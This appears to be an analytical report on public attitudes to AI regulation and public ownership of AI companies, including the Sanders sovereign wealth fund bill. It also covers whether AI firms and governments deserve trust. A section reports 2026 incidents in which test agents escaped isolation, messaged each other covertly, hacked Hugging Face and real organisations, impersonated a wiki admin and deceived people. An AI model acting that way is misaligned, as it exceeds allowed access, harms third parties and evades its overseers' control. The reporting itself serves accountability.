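Pew's figures make it possible to check how much this matters between countries. Germans are less worried about AI than Greeks: 17% are mainly excited, 53% feel both equally and 29% are mainly concerned. If Greeks had the same mixture of feelings but each group kept its present level of trust, the total would be

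(0.17 × 51 + 0.53 × 23 + 0.29 × 16) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 26%

Dividing by 0.99 leaves out the 1% of Germans who gave no answer. Trust in Greece would therefore rise from 22% to about 26%, still far below Germany's 70%. Even among Germans who are mainly concerned about AI, 56% trust their country to regulate it, compared with 51% of excited Greeks. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people may feel relaxed about AI because they already trust the government to control it.

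Experience of AI does not explain the differences well either. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) shows that people in advanced economies report less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones. More than 80% of employees in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with 58% across all 47 countries, though the online samples probably exaggerate AI use in both countries. Yet in Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with only 46% of Nigerians. In the United States, people who used AI often were only slightly less likely than non-users to tell Annenberg that the government had done too little (60% against 67%).

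There is better evidence that people trust a government to regulate AI because they trust it in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. These gaps are much larger than the one between Greeks who are excited about AI and those who are concerned. Americans' low trust in their own government to regulate AI also fits, because their overall trust in the federal government is near its lowest in almost seven decades, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*.

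India provides the clearest sign that many people are not judging AI policy. In Pew's survey, 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI and another 19% did not say how much they had heard. Yet 71% had "a lot" of trust in India to regulate it, so some of them must have trusted their country to regulate something they had never heard of.

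## Do people want public ownership or a state-run programme?

Most Americans like the idea of the public owning part of AI companies. There is less evidence that they want the government to build AI itself, and that evidence is more mixed. Pollsters have mostly asked about plans that appeared in the summer of 2026. Few people had had time to think about these plans, and the questions simplified them.

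### What the Sanders bill would do

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would put a 50% tax on AI companies and make them pay in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, and an investor who owned 10% of it would be left with 5%. The rule would apply to every class of shares, so a founder whose special shares carried 60% of the votes would keep only 30%.

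Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would also apply whenever a company later issued shares, including those it gives to staff. This would keep the government's holding at half.

The bill covers far more than the frontier developers. It would apply to any company with over $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and servers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work, so that the public would get half of the AI business and no share of the rest. Ninety days is very little time to split up a company like Alphabet, which uses AI throughout its search engine.

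The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners. The president would appoint them from lists from House and Senate leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors of each company as those shares allowed. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this cost the company money.

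With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. Sanders wants this power more than the money. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Sanders's team said the figure was 50% so that the public would have a real say in decisions.

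A press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that an annual dividend of 5% would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each. But the bill says that these payments shall not require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is nearly as much as the five largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. They could not easily pay for both, and some AI developers still lose money.

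Payments could also vary a lot. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the bill lists recent amounts of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund owns many kinds of investment, whereas the proposed fund would own only AI and robotics companies.

Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

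### OpenAI's offer and Trump's "I might"

Some AI companies like the general idea of public shareholding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders in early June and told him the public should have equity in AI companies, but not 50%. Fortune reports that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months.

In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had floated the idea of giving the government 5% of its shares, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The talks were at an early stage and could extend to similar stakes in other developers, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

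A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, comes to about $125 per American. If OpenAI paid the 5% dividend that Sanders assumes, each person would get about $6 a year. The stake would also give the government hardly any influence over what OpenAI builds. The government could get more influence from a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, like the one it holds in U.S. Steel. Deutscher writes that it was unclear whether officials wanted one in AI companies.

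| Proposal | Income for each American | Votes | Control of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | About $1,020 a year, if companies could pay a 5% dividend | Half | Could block major decisions, and make them with some private support |
| 5% of OpenAI | About $6 a year on the same assumption | 5% at most, if the shares carry ordinary votes | Almost none |
| Golden share | None from the share itself | A veto on listed decisions | Only over those decisions |
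| Full public ownership and operation | All of the profits, but also the losses | All | Complete |

President Trump has been friendly to the idea of stakes but has not committed to it. In June he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel. His officials disagreed about what to do with the money. Fortune, citing Semafor, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares towards Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

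In an interview published on 1 October, four months after he first spoke of a partnership, Trump told *Time* magazine that he would not nationalise the leading AI developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in that company.

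### Objections and replies

Huddleston and DeHaven fear that a public stake would weaken regulation, but how much it would do so depends on its size. If a safety law cut the companies' value by 20%, the annual payment under the Sanders bill would fall by about $200 a person, or $800 for a family of four, and voters would notice. If the public owned 5% of OpenAI instead, each person would lose little more than a dollar. Any stake that gives the public a large income would therefore also create a large conflict of interest.

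Sanders's supporters can reply that the commission would not be the regulator and that its directors would have to put public safety ahead of profit. But Congress would both write the AI laws and decide how to spend the fund's money. A better reply is that taxes already give the government an interest in these companies' profits, though the fund would make that interest larger and much more visible.

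The bill is drafted as a tax paid in new shares, which may help it against Somin's constitutional objection because nobody would have to hand over a share they already own. But a judge might still see halving the value of a holding as taking half of it. OpenAI's offer avoids this problem because it is voluntary, but it raises the question of what the company would get in return. American Action Forum, which favours free markets, warns that companies with government shareholders could ask for rules that keep out competitors, or for an advantage in winning government contracts.

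The commission could also become a political tool. American Action Forum expects private directors to defer to the government's directors for fear of retaliation. It adds that the same shareholder would have directors on the boards of rival companies, which could lead those companies to act together. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but it gives all the commission's directors the same goals, so a breach would be hard to prove.

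The bill includes several safeguards. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, commissioners could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission uses the same words, but Trump dismissed two members in 2025. A president who wanted to control OpenAI through the fund might therefore try to replace the commissioners first.

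A less obvious problem is the tax on later share issues. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion after paying the initial tax, so the fund and the private owners each have $5 billion. It then raises $1 billion from a new investor and is worth $11 billion. The fund must still own half, or $5.5 billion, and the new investor will insist on shares worth $1 billion. The original private owners are left with $4.5 billion. They have lost $500 million, and would break even only if each new dollar added two dollars to the company's value.

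A company that can pay for its data centres out of profits doesn't have this problem, so the tax would be hardest on start-ups and on loss-making developers such as OpenAI, which would have a strong reason to borrow instead. Sanders might not mind slowing the industry, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But the tax would slow the companies that needed investors, which aren't necessarily the ones taking the greatest risks.

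The Center Square reports that other critics expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill would still treat a company that moves as American if its old shareholders own most of it, or if its executives run it from the United States and it does significant business there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country, so some could still avoid the rule by moving. The rule also could not stop entrepreneurs from founding new companies abroad.

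### The 69% who supported it

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about Senator Bernie Sanders's AI ownership plan on 18 and 19 June, just as he was introducing the bill. It divided them at random into two groups. One group read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and the other read the same sentence with "a Senator" in place of his name.

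| | "A Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |
| Total support | 69% | 64% |

People were randomly assigned to see the name or not, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. But the five-point difference is about as large as its margin of error, so it may not be real. The name seems to have made people on both sides feel more strongly, but those changes are even smaller. Fewer than a quarter of either group strongly supported the plan.

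Party made more difference. Verasight reports that without Sanders's name, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans were in favour. With it, Republican support fell 11 points to 48%. One would expect a socialist's name to lower Republican support, but each group contained only a few hundred Republicans. Support among people under 30 fell 12 points, from 81% to 69%, even though Sanders has long been popular with the young. Chance can evidently produce quite large differences in small groups, so the Republican result needs repeating too.

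The experiment tested only the effect of one name. Respondents did not learn that the government would appoint directors, that Google would have to split up, that chipmakers and robot makers would pay too, or that companies might invest less. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* mentions property rights, investment and the wording of the question as counterarguments, but Verasight's respondents read no arguments on either side.

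Respondents also could not say they were unsure. When Verasight offered that option elsewhere in the same survey, 35% were not sure whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in safety disputes. Many people with no opinion about the share transfer must therefore have picked a side, and "somewhat support" is an easy answer to a plan that seems to give the public something for free. The question also came near the end, after others about job losses, biological weapons and AI that humans can't control, which may have made people less sympathetic to the companies.

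Mentioning a drawback can change such results substantially. In the Fathom survey, support for international cooperation fell by 13 points once it meant giving up some control. If a drawback reduced support for the share transfer by the same amount, support would be 56% without Sanders's name and 51% with it. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that a majority could still support the transfer after hearing one good counterargument, but might not after hearing several.

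People may like the plan more for the income than for the ownership. Earlier in June, Verasight gave about 1,000 adults a list of AI policies and asked which they wanted policymakers to adopt. The most popular was a tax on AI that paid people a dividend, which 39.9% chose, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). This was well below 69%, partly because people had to pick the idea from a list rather than just agree with it.

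People seem to prefer a more direct way of controlling AI than public ownership. In the survey that asked about the Sanders plan, 81% of respondents, including 80% of Republicans, supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. A government can have this power without owning shares in AI companies. The question is easy to agree with, though, because it is only about systems already found to pose a risk.

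### "Public" ownership and "government" ownership

Polls about state shareholding in general conflict. In August 2025, just after Trump announced the Intel deal, 62% of Americans said the government should have a stake in national security companies that receive taxpayers' money, The Washington Times (2025) reported. That question described an exchange in which taxpayers get something back for their money. By July 2026, CNBC had headlined its own poll "Voters wary of government ownership in companies", as listed by Opinion Today (2026).

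The word "government" may explain part of the contrast with Verasight's 69%. Verasight described a fund "owned by the American public", which sounds like something that belongs to the respondent, and did not mention that presidential appointees would run the fund. Americans have little trust in the government to regulate AI, so a question about a "government-controlled fund" might well have drawn less support.

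Many people also dislike the state compelling AI companies to comply with its demands. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. In the survey, 45% opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, and 35% supported it. ITIF is a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology companies. The question was also about military demands that a company had refused, so someone could oppose compelling the company and still want the public to own half of Anthropic.

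### Democrats on public operation

Only one of these polls asked about owning and running AI in a single question, and it covered only Democratic voters. Chance Phillips, a writer who supports nationalisation, commissioned it from the Center for Strategic Politics in September 2026. It asked about "public ownership and operation" of several industries, and far more respondents supported this for AI than opposed it, according to Phillips's *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026).

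Phillips says that a supermajority supports public health care and a public electricity grid, and that a slight majority supports public railways. For AI, Phillips says only that supporters far outnumbered opponents. That could mean 45% in favour, 25% against and the rest undecided, so it doesn't establish that most Democrats want state-run AI. In a version of the article published in Jacobin as *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026), Phillips nonetheless concludes that a politician could benefit from calling for nationalisation. This may be good advice for a Democratic primary, where Republicans mostly don't vote, but support among Democrats is weak evidence of what the country as a whole wants.

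The result also seems to conflict with the Cicero Institute's poll, in which only 7% of Democrats trusted the government most to develop AI. Both findings could be accurate. About half of the Democrats in that poll chose scientists, and some of them may be happy for the public to own an AI laboratory as long as scientists run it.

### Would people pay for it?

A share transfer appears to cost taxpayers nothing, while a state programme would need their money. In May 2024 the research company Public First asked Americans about a long list of AI policies. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 34% called increased government funding of AI research a bad idea, while 22% said it should happen now. Republicans were particularly likely to object. The only other policies on the list with more opponents than supporters were a new tax on using AI models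 and a ban on AI research.

About half the public was open to more funding at some point, so the opposition was not fixed. The question also did not specify the purpose of the research. Few people wanted faster AI development, so some may have opposed the funding because they thought it would speed AI up. Funding for safety testing might have been more popular than funding for a more powerful model.

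Issues & Insights (2025) reported the opposite result from a February 2025 poll, in which a majority backed more government investment in AI. DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, which the article compared to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. A rival's success may have made public spending more attractive, as it did in the late 1950s. But both polls are old by AI standards, and neither included a question about a government laboratory.

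No pollster seems to have asked Americans directly whether they want an Apollo-style or Manhattan-style AI programme, even though politicians often make the comparison. Nobody can therefore cite a poll to show that the public supports or opposes such a programme.

More recent polls suggest that a state-run programme devoted to safety might be more popular than one devoted to competing with China. In Verasight's June survey, 46% of people were very concerned about AI that humans can no longer control or shut down, while 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI. Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll from the autumn, about eight in ten people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

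A useful poll would also have to mention the price. Repeating Apollo's peak effort would cost about $120 billion a year, or roughly $900 per household. A pollster could give this figure to only half the respondents, as Verasight did with Sanders's name. The poll could also vary whether the armed forces, a civilian agency or a company would own the finished model, since the proposals often leave this open.

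## Have companies and governments earned trust?

Polls record whom people trust, but they can't show whether those institutions deserve it. In *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls it "a stupid aim" simply to want more trust in society. She argues that sensible people want to trust only those who deserve it. Whether an institution deserves trust depends on its own conduct, particularly whether it is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Americans' low trust in AI companies is therefore good judgement unless the companies are trustworthy, in which case it is a problem.

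O'Neill thinks institutions can help the public judge whether to trust them by giving people evidence they can use and by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it accepts returns. An AI company does something similar when it lets outsiders inspect its work and publish their findings. But O'Neill warns that clumsy accountability schemes can encourage untrustworthy behaviour, according to a programme summary on Global Player, a British audio service.

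### Two indexes of company conduct

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a Stanford-led index, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use the models after release. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15.

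Some of the fall comes from the researchers changing the index's indicators in 2025, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, and it attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to care about transparency. IBM, which is not a frontier developer, came first. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted reports about themselves, while the researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

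A company can be fully transparent about its practices and still have bad ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to measure the practices themselves. The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

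| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The average overall score is about 1.3, and only Meta's grade rose.

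The institute's campaign against superintelligence affects the index. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Two more, on safety incidents and military use, were new in 2026, so that year's grades are not perfectly comparable with earlier ones. These indicators could shift a grade slightly, but they could hardly explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's grades. They also would not explain why experts who gave Anthropic a B for governance gave no company even a C for existential safety.

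Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all pledged to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, and all four have since weakened or dropped the pledge. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is a reasonable position, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one, but the companies also had competitors when they made the pledges. Anyone who relied on those pledges has learned that a company can withdraw them when they become hard to keep.

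The experts also questioned who has the final say inside the companies. At OpenAI, executives can override the group that advises on safety. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handled the escapes

The index closed its evidence too early to cover the most revealing events of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, both from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed chronology:

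- On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a software store that they could all reach.
- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and some forbidden internet access.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the store, the security team began repairs. Its leaders did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed.
- Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced a breach on 16 July.
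- On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI. It traced the breach to its own agents the next day, then told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed the incident within about a day of understanding what had happened, and in August it published a technical report that was embarrassing to the company. It also let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish separately. This is a good record on honesty, but the company's record on competence is much worse. Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alarm, and a team that had seen the warning signs did not get word to the people who needed it.

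OpenAI was also not fully open. In September, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki in May and impersonated its administrator. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI had apparently known about this for many months without disclosing it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open. In one incident, the model took passwords, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on even though it had identified the system as real. In another, a model published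 a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day the review began and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest break-in dated from April, so without the search, perhaps nobody would ever have known. Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence of honesty, and also shows how much the public depends on that honesty. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that the first review had missed, according to a Reuters headline quoted in The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. SecurityWeek reports that the model in that case had tried to give up on its task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping.

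### What outside reviewers can publish

Companies also report on dangers that outsiders cannot see, such as how much AI is speeding up their own research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, found it less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

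Anthropic's public sentence was therefore probably true but still misleading. The estimate had wide uncertainty on both sides, and Anthropic reported only that it fell short of a round figure. The private report did also say that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

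Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. METR could at least say that the redactions were important and describe in general terms what was missing.

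These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over their reports. OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations, including METR, work inside the company. OpenAI can still redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

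A small calculation shows why a veto matters even if the company never uses it. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. A favourable review then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose that a company can commission three independent reviews and suppress any it dislikes. A careless company will get at least one favourable review 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the time, and a careful one almost always will. A reader who sees one favourable review, and knows that the company could have hidden others, should put the chance that the company is careful at only about 60%. A careful company can therefore benefit from giving up the power to suppress reviews, because its good reviews become more believable.

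Redactions create a different problem, because readers learn the verdict but have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR has shown some independence. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026). In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, with noted exceptions, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted. But all four companies took part voluntarily. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has now told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, though a company that hires its auditor can also replace it.

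### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a company's public account is incomplete. In October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

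Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI investigated the case itself and the evidence is not public. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a reasonable rule while doing something useful. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement among those who remained. If so, OpenAI has lost some of its ability to notice problems like the messages in May, whatever the researchers did. An independent investigator with access to the messages could settle much of this, and OpenAI would have good reason to want one if its account is accurate.

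### Governments as inspectors

The British and American governments each set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Britain's, now the AI Security Institute, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Congress allowed the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so neither institute needs a frontier developer's budget. But both compete with AI companies for staff, and $10 million would not pay for many people with the necessary skills.

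AI agents have also escaped the British institute's control. During a test of hacking ability, agents it was running invented human identities and used them to try to deceive people. The institute published a report on the incident, so it can be open about its failures, but containing these systems is evidently no easier for a public body than for a company.

American officials have been less open about how they judge models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating what frontier AI can do, but decided not to publish it. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But the government has also begun to act on its judgements. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend Anthropic's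 Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and it later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a suspension is based on the model's danger or on the government's opinion of the company. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic makes the second possibility a reasonable concern.

Some officials also have money in the industry. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had investments in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the report, and the White House had given him waivers from conflict-of-interest rules. Trump's own disclosures in August 2025 included bonds issued by Meta and the chipmaker Qualcomm. A bond gives its owner less reason to favour a company than a share does, because it pays a fixed amount however well the company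 performs. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not apply to the president. The heads of AI companies have far more at stake than either man, but they don't claim to be neutral.

### The school strike in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. The case is the most serious test so far of whether a government will account for its use of AI, and much about it remains unknown.

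American forces used AI to help choose targets in the campaign. Their main system was Palantir's Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) credits the *Washington Post* with first reporting the link to Claude. *Newsweek* reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The public record does not establish that any AI system selected the school. If the target list was out of date, people could have made the same mistake without AI, although using AI might have left less time to catch it.

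The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that such a use would not have broken the company's rules because a human made the final decision. His answer is unsatisfying, but a supplier probably can see little of what happens on a classified network. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised Anthropic for its reported link to the strike before anyone had established what Claude did. The Pentagon, which has the records, has not been graded so far.

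### Companies and governments on the same measures

| | Frontier developers | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Own risk and incident reports, mostly voluntary | Officials' investments, by law; evaluation framework and Minab findings unpublished |
| Independent inspection | Evaluators whom the company admits, subject to redaction | Congress, courts and inspectors general, with less access to secret work |
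| Penalties | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers, suspended models | Lawsuits where Congress allows them |
| Removal of leaders | Directors and shareholders | Voters and Congress; the president, for most officials |

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more about their agents' break-ins than the Defense Department has about Minab. This is a somewhat unfair comparison, because an inquiry into a wartime strike involves military secrets and possible crimes. But the comparison is still evidence against the assumption that being public makes an institution more open.

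By law, the government faces stronger inspection than AI companies do. Congress can demand documents from a department, and inspectors general can examine it without its permission, whereas the outside evaluator METR can see only what a company agrees to show. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general within days of taking office in January 2025. A company that expelled its evaluators would look just as bad and also have to explain itself to customers and, increasingly, to regulators.

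Companies face heavier penalties than governments. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the escapes, though neither had imposed a fine for the break-ins by early December. A family in Minab has almost no way to sue the United States, because the law that lets people claim damages from the government excludes claims arising from combat or from injuries abroad.

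Voters can remove a president, though only every four years and for many reasons besides AI, while a company's users have no vote on who runs it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders could not dismiss him even if they all agreed. Governments therefore clearly have better ways to remove leaders, at least over decisions that voters know about.

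### Do audits make people more trusting?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether independent audits of a frontier developer change how much the public trusts it. The nearest evidence is about labels on AI products. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, in a sample that matched the census. Respondents considered low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI, with and without a label showing that an auditor had approved the system. The label significantly raised their trust and their willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but less so worries about how well the system worked.

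The survey asked people about imagined products, and responses to a label on a medical app may not reveal much about attitudes to OpenAI. It also showed that a label can raise trust, but not that people can tell a good audit from a bad one. An experiment closer to O'Neill's question would give some participants a favourable audit of a developer, others a critical one, and others a favourable audit that the developer had paid for and could have suppressed. Trust ought to rise in the first group, fall in the second and hardly change in the third. If it rose in all three, audits would improve companies' reputations but be of little use to the public.
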